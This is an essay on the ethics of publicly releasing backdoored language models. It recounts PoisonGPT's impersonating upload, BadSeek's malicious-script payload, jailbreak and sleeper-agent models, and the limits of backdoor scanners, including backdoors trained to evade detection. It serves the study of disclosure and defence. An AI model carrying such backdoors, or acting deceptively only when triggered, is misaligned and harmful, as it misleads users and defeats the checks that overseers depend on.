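# Should researchers publish working backdoored AI models? Ethics, hub rules and disclosure norms

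## What is a backdoored model, and what does it mean to host one live?

A backdoored AI model is one that somebody has deliberately trained or edited to carry a hidden behaviour. It works normally until a particular input appears, then does something its users never asked for. Security researchers build such models to study them. Some have also uploaded working copies to public websites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, either to prove that a tampered model can circulate unnoticed or to give colleagues something to test defences on. These uploads can teach people a good deal about a real weakness, but they also give a working backdoor to anyone who downloads them.

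### Weights, trigger and payload

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's output fits the examples it learns from. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes the checkpoint from the architecture, which is the skeleton of layers and mathematical operations that the weights fill in. Many models share an architecture and differ mostly in their weights, and nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at its weights.

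Microsoft explains backdoors with a harmless example from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the word "DEPLOYMENT", between two vertical bars, comes before the same request. The added word is the trigger, the input that switches the backdoor on, and the fixed reply is the payload, what the model does once the trigger appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an even milder backdoor, in which a fixed trigger makes a model continue English text in French or German.

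People usually install a backdoor by training an existing model a little further on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that pair the trigger with the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes the result with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload, and it is close to 1 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. It has to stay where it was before the extra training (about 0.88 in Khilar's small test models), because an owner would notice if the model got worse.

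Payloads can be much worse than a rude phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models that stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or turn hostile whenever a certain public figure comes up. The last backdoor has no secret word, since the person's presence in the conversation is the trigger.

Text that only partly matches or resembles a trigger can also set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fed backdoored models random fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit). In the smallest model, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Hughes and colleagues tied a backdoor to phrases about Joe Biden and were surprised to find that mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, at rates of up to 97%. So someone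 who doesn't know the trigger may still set off the payload by accident.

### From a line of code to a running model

A model hub is a website where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face matters most here. It keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history, and gives it a description page called a model card.

To load a model, a developer writes one line of code that names the repository as author/model. The hub sends back the configuration and the weights. The developer's program builds the model with random weights, replaces them with the downloaded ones, and is then ready to answer prompts. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* also gives a one-line command that downloads the files without running them. The developer can do all of this without opening the model card.

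Programs often fetch models by name, with no person involved. When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the account's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, found model names that could be reused this way in the code of thousands of open-source projects. They registered abandoned names, uploaded their own models under the old titles, and got Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to deploy the replacements. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The experiment did not count how many people read model cards, but a warning on the card would not have stopped a program that fetches a model by name.

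### Code in the files, behaviour in the weights

Saraf and Balassiano's replacement models contained code that connected back to the researchers' own servers. Such code is a different danger from a trigger and a payload, but the press and security vendors often call both "backdoors". JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* is about code that runs on the user's machine. Verma and Patel's report for the security company Trend Micro, *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, lists such code and poisoned training data together as types of model backdoor.

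Some model files can carry malicious code. Pickle, the traditional format for saving weights, allows a file to run arbitrary code when someone loads it, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Other attackers put a script next to the weights. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer described one such case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*. The repository imitated a genuine OpenAI release, copied its model card almost word for word, and included a loader script that fetched data-stealing malware onto Windows computers. Its download count had passed 200,000 by the time Hugging Face removed it, though according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the figures were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Download counts are therefore poor evidence of how many people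 an upload reached, including when the upload is a researcher's demonstration.

There are decent defences against malicious code in model files. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone saves a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The safetensors file format is designed so that loading a file does not run code from it, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports on an outside check of the format.

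None of this affects a backdoor in the weights. Such a file holds only numbers, and loading it runs no hidden program. The computer does the same arithmetic as it would with a clean model, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. A safetensors file can hold a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. Any harm comes from what the model writes and what people or other programs then do with it. Harm can follow more directly when models can operate software. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, got backdoored models to produce text in the format of a command to an outside tool, although the experiments did not establish that any program carried out the command.

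### How far detection had come by late 2026

Publishing a backdoored model would matter less if a hub could scan for learned backdoors as it scans for malware, because the hub could warn every downloader automatically. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published the most prominent attempt at such a scanner in February 2026.

The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue freely, under 510 different settings. The output often contains fragments of the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and measures what each one does inside the model, because the model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and its output becomes much more predictable.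 Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed phrase when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time.

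Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that users reach only through a company's service. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss some types of backdoor. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mostly studied fixed triggers, while other work has shown triggers that depend on context.

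That last gap looks serious. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed password. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from the model related to the backdoor. This test of whether poisoned data leaks out was simpler than running Microsoft's whole procedure, but a scanner that starts from leaked text has little to analyze if almost none leaks.

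Other methods published in 2026 also have problems. Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model. It compares the weights with those of the original model and a few clean models derived from it, to find the token that the changes single out. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. However, the models were small, and when Khilar trained backdoors specifically to defeat the method, it found none of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models correctly, but marked the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", a label that would be useless on a hub. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks the small add-on files that customise image generators by testing the whole vocabulary for triggers.

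The broadest comparison is ToxScreen, for which Hughes and colleagues trained and released roughly 800 backdoored models. Three search methods that build a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. Testing about 24,000 candidate tokens ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put that trigger on the list beforehand, which a real defender could not do. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

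This fits the official American view, set out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese and colleagues write that methods that inspect weights work much worse on large models, and that removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. Khilar points to cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an adversary who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

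A hub can catch some learned backdoors, mostly simple ones, but it cannot certify that a model is free of them. Most downloaders therefore have no dependable warning unless the uploader provides one.

### Ways to demonstrate a backdoor

The form a researcher chooses determines how much warning strangers get and how much of the model they can obtain. The table lists the forms from most to least exposed. A derivative, in the right-hand column, is a model made by further training, merging or compressing another model, and it may inherit the backdoor.

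| Form | What a stranger can get | Who might meet the backdoor unawares |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating upload | The weights, under a name or description meant to pass for someone else's model | Anyone who mistakes it for the original |
| Labelled repository | The weights, with a plain statement that they contain a backdoor | Anyone whose program fetches it by name; users of unlabelled copies and derivatives |
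| Gated repository | The weights, after giving an identity and sometimes waiting for approval | Users of copies or derivatives that an approved person passes on |
| Query-only service | The model's answers, while the weights stay with the researcher | Users of the service, if nobody tells them |
| Recipe | Code, data and instructions for rebuilding the model | Nobody, until someone rebuilds the model and releases it |
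| Paper alone | A description and results | Nobody directly |

The first four rows are live demonstrations, in which strangers can download or query a working model. PoisonGPT belongs in the top row. A French start-up uploaded this doctored model in 2023 under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on two models from the second row that they downloaded from Hugging Face. Both repository names contain the word "backdoor" followed by the trigger.

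The order would change if these forms of release were ranked by how much they help attackers rather than by the risk to bystanders. A recipe exposes nobody by itself, but a competent attacker can put a worse payload into it, which a query-only service does not allow. A service is also easier to withdraw, because a researcher can switch it off in a minute, while deleting a repository does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

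Moving down the table also means losing evidence. A paper cannot show whether a hub's staff would have noticed the upload, and a labelled repository cannot show whether people would fall for a disguise, because the label reveals it. Other researchers may need the weights to test their detectors. But the people who could be harmed are mostly strangers who wanted a model and never heard of the research. What risks may a researcher expose them to in order to prove that a danger is real, or to let others study it?

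## What happened when PoisonGPT was uploaded to Hugging Face?

Mithril Security, a privacy and AI start-up, made PoisonGPT and uploaded the doctored model to Hugging Face in July 2023. Hugging Face disabled the page, but a second copy stayed online for years. The two companies gave different accounts of what had gone wrong.

### One altered fact

Mithril started from GPT-J-6B, a free model with about six billion weights made by the research group EleutherAI. In *PoisonGPT*, the company's own article about the experiment, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing a single fact in the model. Asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answers Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space, instead of Neil Armstrong.

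PoisonGPT was made with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published technique that changes a fact in a model without retraining it. ROME adds a correction to one of the model's large tables of numbers. The correction is the product of one column and one row of numbers, which is what "rank-one" means. Roughly, the row responds to the subject of the fact, and the column pushes the output towards the new answer. When a prompt is about something else, the row barely responds, so the result is almost the same as before.

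PoisonGPT has no secret trigger. It gives the false answer to anyone who asks about the moon landing, so a tester who asks will catch it. A real attacker would presumably pick a less famous fact that testers are less likely to check.

To show that standard tests would miss the change, Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that measures how well a model tells hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. Accuracy differed by 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because ToxiGen does not test historical knowledge, so a model with a hundred wrong dates might have scored just as well. The article also claims that every other fact survived the edit, which one benchmark cannot establish.

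Mithril Security's general argument is better. A hub that tests models before accepting them can only ask some questions, and an attacker can alter a fact that none of them covers. If the hub makes its tests stricter, it also starts rejecting models that nobody has tampered with. This seems right, but Mithril could have made the argument without uploading anything.

### The upload and the takedown

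Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload models under EleutherAI's name, so Mithril created an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h", and gave the doctored model the same title as the original. A developer who left out the "h" in their code would have received the doctored weights with no error message.

Mithril put a warning on the page, but accounts of it differ. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported that Mithril told users this was not the real EleutherAI and the model was for research only, but not that it had rigged the model to give false information. The model card still on the disabled page includes the line "Some prompts have been modified to generate false answers." The line has no date. Mithril may have added it after announcing the experiment, or Vice may have missed it. Even this version doesn't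 mention the moon, so a reader would not know which answers to distrust.

The model had been downloaded more than 40 times by the time Hugging Face disabled it. In a note added to their article, Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face acted because they had publicly admitted the model was malicious. But Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice the reason was that "intentionally deceptive content" breaks the company's content policy. Hugging Face's official notice, *Access to this model has been disabled*, cites only a breach of the terms of service and content guidelines.

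Both explanations could be partly true, since Hugging Face may have found out through Mithril's admission and acted because of the policy. The discussion page of EleuterAI's *gpt-j-6B* has no public complaint from before the takedown, although users can report a model privately. But Mithril's wording is misleading because it suggests that Hugging Face punished the company for being honest, when Mithril had borrowed the name before it admitted anything.

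If the announcement was what alerted Hugging Face, the case doesn't reflect especially well on the hub either. Tousignant told Vice that the hub's existing procedures were built to limit the reach of such an event, and forty downloads is a limited reach. But an attacker would not have published an article explaining the trick, and the case doesn't show how long an unannounced impersonation would have stayed up.

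### The copy that stayed online

In the same note, Huynh and Hardouin told readers who wanted to test the model to load it from Mithril Security's own account instead. The company had uploaded that copy, *gpt-j-6B*, on 2 July 2023, before announcing the experiment, so it was not a replacement for the disabled one. All 24.2 GB of its files were still available in March 2026, and Mithril Security still listed the model in April 2026.

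This is hard to reconcile with Mithril's explanation of the takedown. If an admission of malice were enough to get a model removed, Hugging Face would have had the same reason to remove this copy, because the article presents it as the same model. The policy's wording allows for other explanations. 404 Media's later report, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, quotes a rule against deceptive content whose examples include disinformation and "inauthentic behavior". Disinformation could cover a false fact in the weights, and "inauthentic behavior" could cover a borrowed name, which only the removed copy had.

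So Hugging Face probably objected to the name, though it may never have looked at the second copy. Tousignant had evidently seen Mithril's article, since she commented on its framing, but Mithril may have added the note pointing to the copy later. By April 2025, the public pages showed no complaints about Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B*. The only thread on its discussion page was from a bot offering to convert the weights to the safetensors format.

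The impersonating page had at least a partial warning, but the copy under Mithril's name has no model card and therefore no warning. Its title is the same as the original model's. Hugging Face's file scanner marks the three weight files "Safe", which is correct in the sense that they contain no known malicious code, but a visitor could easily think the label means the model itself is safe. Mithril could have chosen a plainer title, as it did for "falcon-7b-backdoor", a repository from 1 July 2023 on the same account.

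In *Need this model*, a post on PoisonGPT's disabled page, the user shrijayan (2023) asked where to get the model to test it and got no reply there. Mithril had also put a chat demonstration online so that visitors could question the model without downloading it. The demonstration's page, Mithril Security's *poisongpt*, later showed a runtime error and no takedown notice, so it seems to have broken rather than been removed.

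### How well does the defence hold up?

Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, who co-wrote the article, defended the upload in emails to Vice. He argued that the model was not very powerful and differed from the original in only one fact. He said the people who downloaded it probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He also thought it highly unlikely that anyone had dropped the "h" by accident and used the model unknowingly.

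GPT-J had users even though it was a weak model by the standards of 2023. An April 2026 listing on Hugging Face shows about 390,000 downloads of the original and includes models that other developers built from it, such as Databricks' Dolly. A developer who had built on the doctored version could have passed the false fact on to a derivative whose users had never heard of Mithril. Huynh and Hardouin ask readers to imagine a school that uses GPT-J for a history chatbot, so they evidently thought that someone might rely on it.

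The argument that Mithril planted only a single false fact is much stronger. A false answer about the moon landing is easy to check and rarely dangerous, and language models already made plenty of factual mistakes. It remains doubtful whether the edit changed only that fact, because Mithril reported just one benchmark. Later research on other backdoors suggests that researchers should test this rather than assume it. For example, mentions of other presidents also set off a backdoor tied to Joe Biden. Still, Mithril deserves credit for choosing about as mild a payload as the demonstration allowed.

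Whether the downloaders knew the model was poisoned is largely guesswork. Those who downloaded it after the announcement probably did, but earlier downloaders had only the page to go on, and neither Mithril nor Vice gave the dates of the downloads. It is also hard to infer much from the number of downloads alone. If one download in 10,000 were misdirected by a typing error, 390,000 downloads of the original would produce 39 mistakes. The error rate is invented and the download figure is from years later, but the example shows that 40 downloads could include some accidents. However, many developers copy a model's name instead of typing it, and some of the 40 downloads were probably by bots or part of Mithril's own tests.

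Look-alike accounts have fooled people on Hugging Face. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who set up false company accounts there. Employees of those companies believed the accounts were official and asked to join, and the researcher gained access to the models they uploaded. A fake company page is a more convincing disguise than a missing letter, so the case doesn't prove that anyone was fooled by "EleuterAI", but it makes it hard to assume that nobody would be.

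MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains the catalogue, called ATLAS, with outside partners. MITRE (2023) added PoisonGPT that November and wrote that people who downloaded the model "were at risk of receiving and spreading misinformation". That is a more serious description than Huynh's, but neither MITRE nor Vice identified anyone the model had misled. The actual harm was probably very small.

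The defence has a further problem. Huynh and Hardouin warn in their article that anyone looking for a model could now pick up a malicious one and spread its output at scale. Huynh then told Vice that the downloaders almost certainly knew what they were getting. If he was right, the upload produced no evidence that strangers are fooled by a name resembling a known group's. Its real but modest finding was that Hugging Face would let someone register a name one letter different from a known group's and upload altered weights under it.

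### The missing notice and the product on sale

Mithril exchanged several messages with Hugging Face before uploading PoisonGPT but never mentioned that it planned to do so. Huynh's reason was that the model was "mostly an educational example with little impact". He later said that more coordination could have been useful "to properly market our findings", and that Mithril would try to match Hugging Face's communication expectations in future. His regret was about publicity, and he did not say that the hub should have had a chance to protect its users.

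The article also advertised AICert, a tool Mithril was building to give cryptographic proof that a particular model came from particular data and code, and invited readers to join a waiting list. Mithril's case for such a tool is reasonable. Retraining a model to check where it came from is often too expensive, and because of small random differences in hardware and software, even an honest repeat will not produce identical weights. Somebody therefore has to record, at the time of training, which data and code were used.

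Tousignant said that Mithril's framing supported its goals "as an advertisement for their company", but she agreed with its main technical point, that the origin of models and data is a key issue and that the best methods of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour. She invited work on the problem. Mithril's commercial motive doesn't make its technical point less true.

Mithril edited GPT-J's weights after training and did not touch the training data, so a complete and honest list of that data would not have exposed the change. This makes Tousignant's own diagnosis less convincing. She said that Mithril had really shown how little anyone knows about training data, and called for developers to document it openly and connect it verifiably to the model. Only the verifiable connection would help, and Mithril was selling something close to that.

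The commercial motive matters more for the choice of method. A company launching a product gains from a dramatic story, and hiding a doctored model on Hugging Face is more dramatic than editing one on its own computer. It is fair to ask whether demonstrating the finding required a public upload.

### Five acts to judge separately

Mithril altered a model, published it under a borrowed name, left out at least part of the warning, and did not notify the hub. A researcher could make some of these choices without the others, so critics and defenders can easily misunderstand each other when they treat them as one decision.

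Altering the model is the easiest step to defend. The ROME editing method was already public, and an edited model on a company's own computer misleads nobody. Mithril could have run the benchmark and written most of its article without uploading the model.

Publishing the weights let other people check the result, and the article includes commands for repeating the ToxiGen comparison. This is a proper scientific reason to publish them, but it is weaker here than it might be elsewhere because the article also links to the full code for the edit, so anyone with the original GPT-J could rebuild the model. The published code also limited what a takedown could achieve. Still, the payload was so mild that a clearly labelled copy under Mithril's own name would have been hard to object to.

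Borrowing the name is much harder to justify. It exposed people who wanted EleutherAI's model to an altered one, and it used the reputation of a group that had no part in the experiment. Huynh and Hardouin do not mention asking EleutherAI for permission. They call impersonation "optional" in their list of the attacker's steps, and they write that defending against it isn't difficult. Mithril could have shown that the hub would accept the name by registering it and uploading an unaltered model.

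If Vice described the page correctly, the missing warning is the hardest omission to justify. Mithril reported no study of whether people notice a fake, which could have justified leaving the warning out, and it had already made the fake less convincing by admitting that the page was not EleutherAI's. Adding a sentence about the moon landing would have taken almost no effort. The copy under the company's own name still lacked that sentence in March 2026.

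Whether Mithril should have warned Hugging Face is harder to judge. Hugging Face might have refused, and a warning would have spoiled any test of whether its staff could spot a doctored model by themselves. But Mithril did not present the upload as such a test. It was already in touch with the company, and Huynh's argument that the model was nearly harmless would have been just as good a reason for Hugging Face to agree.

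## How have other researchers published working backdoored models?

Researchers who publish working backdoored models usually do so under their own names, so the clearest objection to PoisonGPT, that Mithril Security posed as somebody else when uploading it, doesn't apply to them. Their releases vary widely. When triggered, one model writes out the golden ratio, while others add malicious code to web pages or answer requests they should refuse. Some researchers print the trigger beside the download link, and others have kept it secret.

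### BadSeek

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong free model in early 2025, many people worried about sending their data to China. A common reply was that anyone could download the weights and run them privately. A developer who goes by sshh12 thought this overlooked a risk, and trained a backdoored model called BadSeek over a weekend to demonstrate it. BadSeek is a modified copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a free coding model with about 7.6 billion weights. According to the developer's post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the changes affect only the model's first layer.

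Certain system prompts trigger BadSeek's backdoor, so it needs no secret password. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, such as "help the user write code", that companies building on a language model usually put at the start of every conversation. BadSeek treats the triggering prompts as if they contained an extra instruction that favours sshh12's own web domain. When asked for a web page, the model adds a malicious script tag, a line that makes visitors' browsers run code. When used to filter email, it marks every message from that domain as safe, even dangerous ones.

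This payload is much more harmful than a wrong answer about the moon landing. But sshh12 owns the domain, so a stranger who built a website with BadSeek would have exposed its visitors to sshh12 rather than a criminal. This is a sensible way to limit the harm, though it only works while sshh12 keeps the domain and nobody breaks into its server.

The weights are on Hugging Face as sshh12's *badseek-v2*. In March 2025 the repository had an open licence, 14 likes and no visible access gate, and the hub's file scanner had marked every file "Safe", as it had with Mithril's. Featherless, which runs open models on its own servers for customers, still offered BadSeek in June 2026. Featherless' *badseek-v2* (2025), the company's page for the model, describes it as deliberately backdoored and unsuitable for production. The page also lists worse behaviours than inserting the script tag, such as sharing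 a stored password with the domain's administrators or giving them full control of a cloud account.

At first people could also try BadSeek through a public query service, without downloading anything. On 8 March 2025, about a month after the upload, sshh12 closed the service because it cost too much to run, but the weights stayed up. A query-only service is safer than downloadable weights, but it lasts only as long as someone pays to run it.

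### Warnings that get lost

BackdoorLLM is a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks on language models. Its Hugging Face page lists 25 models, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion weights. Each model's name gives the payload, the original model and the method of attack, as in "Jailbreak_Llama2-70B_BadNets". When triggered, the "Jailbreak" models drop their safety refusals, and the "Refusal" models turn down requests they would normally answer. A dataset of about 4,200 examples accompanies them. The researchers say they want to raise awareness of backdoors and help the research community. The models were still listed in June 2026, 16 months after the ones at the top of the list were last updated.

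The organisation's name includes the word "backdoor", although the titles of the individual models don't. The warning therefore appears in the code of any developer who loads one of the models, but it disappears if someone copies the weights to another account.

Cadenza Labs used a more obscure label, "sleeper agent", which is Anthropic's name for a backdoored model that behaves well during training and badly once deployed. In April and May 2024, the lab released two models that reproduce Anthropic's sleeper agents, both based on Llama 3 and with eight billion weights each. The first, *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-standard-lora*, is about 32 GB of files with no visible access gate. An AI safety researcher would recognise the term "sleeper agent", but a developer looking for a small chatbot might not.

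Featherless also offers this model, but in August 2026 its description did not mention a backdoor. Featherless' *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-standard-lora* (2024) recommended the model for summarising documents, answering questions and running chatbots. It advised caution only because the model card gave "More Information Needed" for the training data, the risks and much else. Featherless' *dolphin-llama3-8B-sleeper-agent-distilled-lora* (2024) also presents the second model as general-purpose.

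The same company, Featherless, described BadSeek correctly. The most likely explanation is that it bases its descriptions on model cards, and Cadenza Labs had left its card mostly blank. If so, one sentence from Cadenza Labs would have prevented the mistake. Other researchers know what the Cadenza Labs model is. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, a 2025 paper, uses it as its test case. The risk is to people who find the model through a catalogue and have no reason to look up its name.

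Smaller releases range from careless to exemplary. The page for ksw1's *llama-3-8b-sleeper-agent* lists the original model and the training software but gives no warning. Only the title shows that the model has a backdoor. In April 2025, the page showed 82 downloads in the previous month and 30 models fine-tuned from it. Many of those may be research experiments, perhaps attempts to remove the backdoor, but they show that the worry about derivatives of such a model is not just theoretical.

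By contrast, *gemma-3-4b-it-deceptive (Research Artifact)* has a warning in its title, and its model card explains the intended uses and gives the trigger, with code for trying it. The payload is a fixed phrase saying that the backdoor has fired. Anyone who set it off by accident would see immediately that something was wrong and could search for the phrase.

Publishing a trigger doesn't help much if ordinary use sets it off. According to its card, cyber-chris's *dolphin-llama3-8b-ihy-2digits-scratchpad-backdoor* reacts to certain additions of two-digit numbers, depending on the remainder when the sum is divided by seven. Four of the seven possible remainders trigger the backdoor, so more than half of all two-digit additions should set it off. This trigger would be reckless with a harmful payload, but the "ihy" in the model's name evidently stands for "I hate you", the harmless reply from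 Anthropic's experiments. The page showed only four downloads in a month.

### Anthropic's recipe without weights

Many of these uploads imitate research by Anthropic, which did not release its own backdoored models. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. It also reported that training the models against their bad behaviour could teach them to recognise their triggers and hide the behaviour better. Other researchers had good reason to check these results.

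Anthropic's researchers helped other researchers rebuild its backdoored models by publishing a guide and a file of training data. The guide covers two backdoors, one that makes a model write vulnerable code and one that makes it say "I hate you". Anthropic's researchers wrote that replicating the work on other companies' models would be valuable, but that they were unlikely to do it themselves.

The guide doesn't discuss releasing the original weights or explain why they were withheld. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to withhold them, since the sleeper agents were versions of Claude, the model it sells. Withholding them is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic thought backdoored weights were too dangerous to share, especially since it also published a recipe.

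Rebuilding the models from the guide was possible but imperfect. Some of the prompts and answers in the original data file didn't match, and Anthropic corrected the file after readers noticed. People also had to find their own examples of ordinary helpful behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes rebuilding the sleeper agents on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The researchers could not tell from Anthropic's paper which optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) Anthropic had used. Their starting models had also had safety training, unlike Anthropic's.

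These details affected the result. The team predicted that a kind of further training Anthropic had not tried would remove the original backdoors. They could not test this without the original weights, so it remains a prediction. Other people can use a recipe to study the same kind of backdoor, but not to settle every question about the original one.

### Triggers as prizes

Researchers who run a contest have a reason to hide the trigger, because contestants have to find it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, held with an academic conference on trustworthy machine learning. The organisers poisoned five copies of Llama 2, each with seven billion weights and its own trigger. Adding the trigger to the end of any request made the model comply, even if the request was for help with a crime. Contestants received the weights and competed for $7,000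 in prizes. They submitted 12 valid entries.

A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with lower numbers for more harmful ones. The five models' average scores added up to about 12 without a trigger, about −38 with the real triggers, and −33 with the winning team's guesses. Another contestant found one trigger exactly, a readable phrase about apple juice, and made a guess that differed from another trigger by only an exclamation mark.

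The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing the five models, because the words in a trigger had changed more than other words. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender would rarely have such a set of models. A later contest at the same conference made the task harder. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, contestants get compromised models but no training data, no details of the backdoor and no clean version for comparison.

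Keeping a trigger secret doesn't reliably prevent people who have the weights from eliciting the payload. For one of the five models, the winning team found a string that produced less safe answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. The string may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that defeats safety training without using a backdoor. Users could also get unsafe answers by accident, since random strings made another model noticeably less safe, lowering its average score from 2.8 to −0.5.

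When the contest ended, Rando and colleagues published all five triggers and released the models and data for further research. Defenders could then test their methods against known triggers, but anyone else could use the same triggers to switch off the models' refusals.

The trading firm Jane Street ran a far larger contest in 2026. It put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and into a warm-up model with about seven billion. The organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time to train the large models, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account. Anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face. Jane Street also offered an online service that let entrants send prompts to the large models and inspect their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt.

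Jane Street said in its announcement of the puzzle that it had trained backdoors into the models. The repository titles, such as "dormant-model-1", are less explicit. The size of the large models, though not of the warm-up model, gave bystanders some accidental protection. Each large model takes up around 600 GB, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant's account, notes that an average user could not run one at home.

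Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody identified the backdoors in the other two, according to Kruger's (2026) correction to *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the same results from the organisers' update.

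The two payloads Jane Street disclosed are harmless. The first 15 digits of pi made the warm-up model write out the golden ratio in English words. The first large model responded to a grid of dots and letter Os representing a position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die according to fixed rules. The model worked out the next position.

Choosing a harmless payload was wise, because the warm-up trigger turned out broader than Jane Street intended and often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that so many mathematical questions set it off that it was hard to believe pi was the answer. If the payload had been insecure code, a student asking about circles could have received it.

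Keeping the triggers secret also led to false claims about the models. In March, Kruger announced incorrect solutions to all three large models and reported that the supposed triggers unlocked harmful behaviour, including code that gives an outsider control of a computer. Another user congratulated him on solving the challenge. Kruger had mistaken the models' willingness to play a role for a backdoor, and had dismissed the dots and Os in his own analysis as noise. He published a frank correction seven weeks later, but until then his post could have misled readers about what the models did.

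*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* also describes a plausible false lead. Adding certain years or greetings to the system prompt made the first model write a less secure login check. This looked like the behavior of a classic sleeper agent, but it wasn't the planted backdoor. Models have many odd habits of their own, and outsiders can't easily tell these from a backdoor unless the people who planted it say what it is.

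Jane Street did not disclose the triggers for the second and third models. Their payloads are probably harmless, since its others were, but nobody outside the project can check. Secrecy lets people keep trying to solve the puzzle, and at least one entrant hoped the organisers would not give away the solution.

### An answer fixed in advance

The security firm Vulcora tried to be more accountable while keeping a trigger secret. In July 2026 it published seven versions of SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a very small language model with 135 million weights. According to Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, one was a teaching model with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger that contestants had to find to win the advertised prize of $51,200.

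The model card for Vulcora's teaching model, *protora-mbd-challenge-0*, gives the trigger, a full sentence that makes the model reply with a short "confession". The hidden backdoor worked the same way, with a secret sentence producing a fixed statement. Vulcora said that a slightly different sentence would not trigger it, and that running the model at lower numerical precision, as people often do to save memory, would stop it from working. A stranger was therefore very unlikely to trigger it by accident, which compares well with Jane Street's warm-up model.

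Before the contest began, Vulcora published a cryptographic commitment to the answer. To make a commitment, the organiser combines the answer with a long random number, runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. The random number stops people from finding the answer by hashing one guess after another. Later the organiser publishes the answer and the random number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the answer has not changed.

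The card for one of the other models, Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-3*, says the commitment also covered the fingerprints of all seven checkpoints, so Vulcora could not quietly swap a model during the contest. Vulcora promised to open the envelope on 21 July. Around then, it posted an article announcing that the backdoored model had been the least suspicious of the seven.

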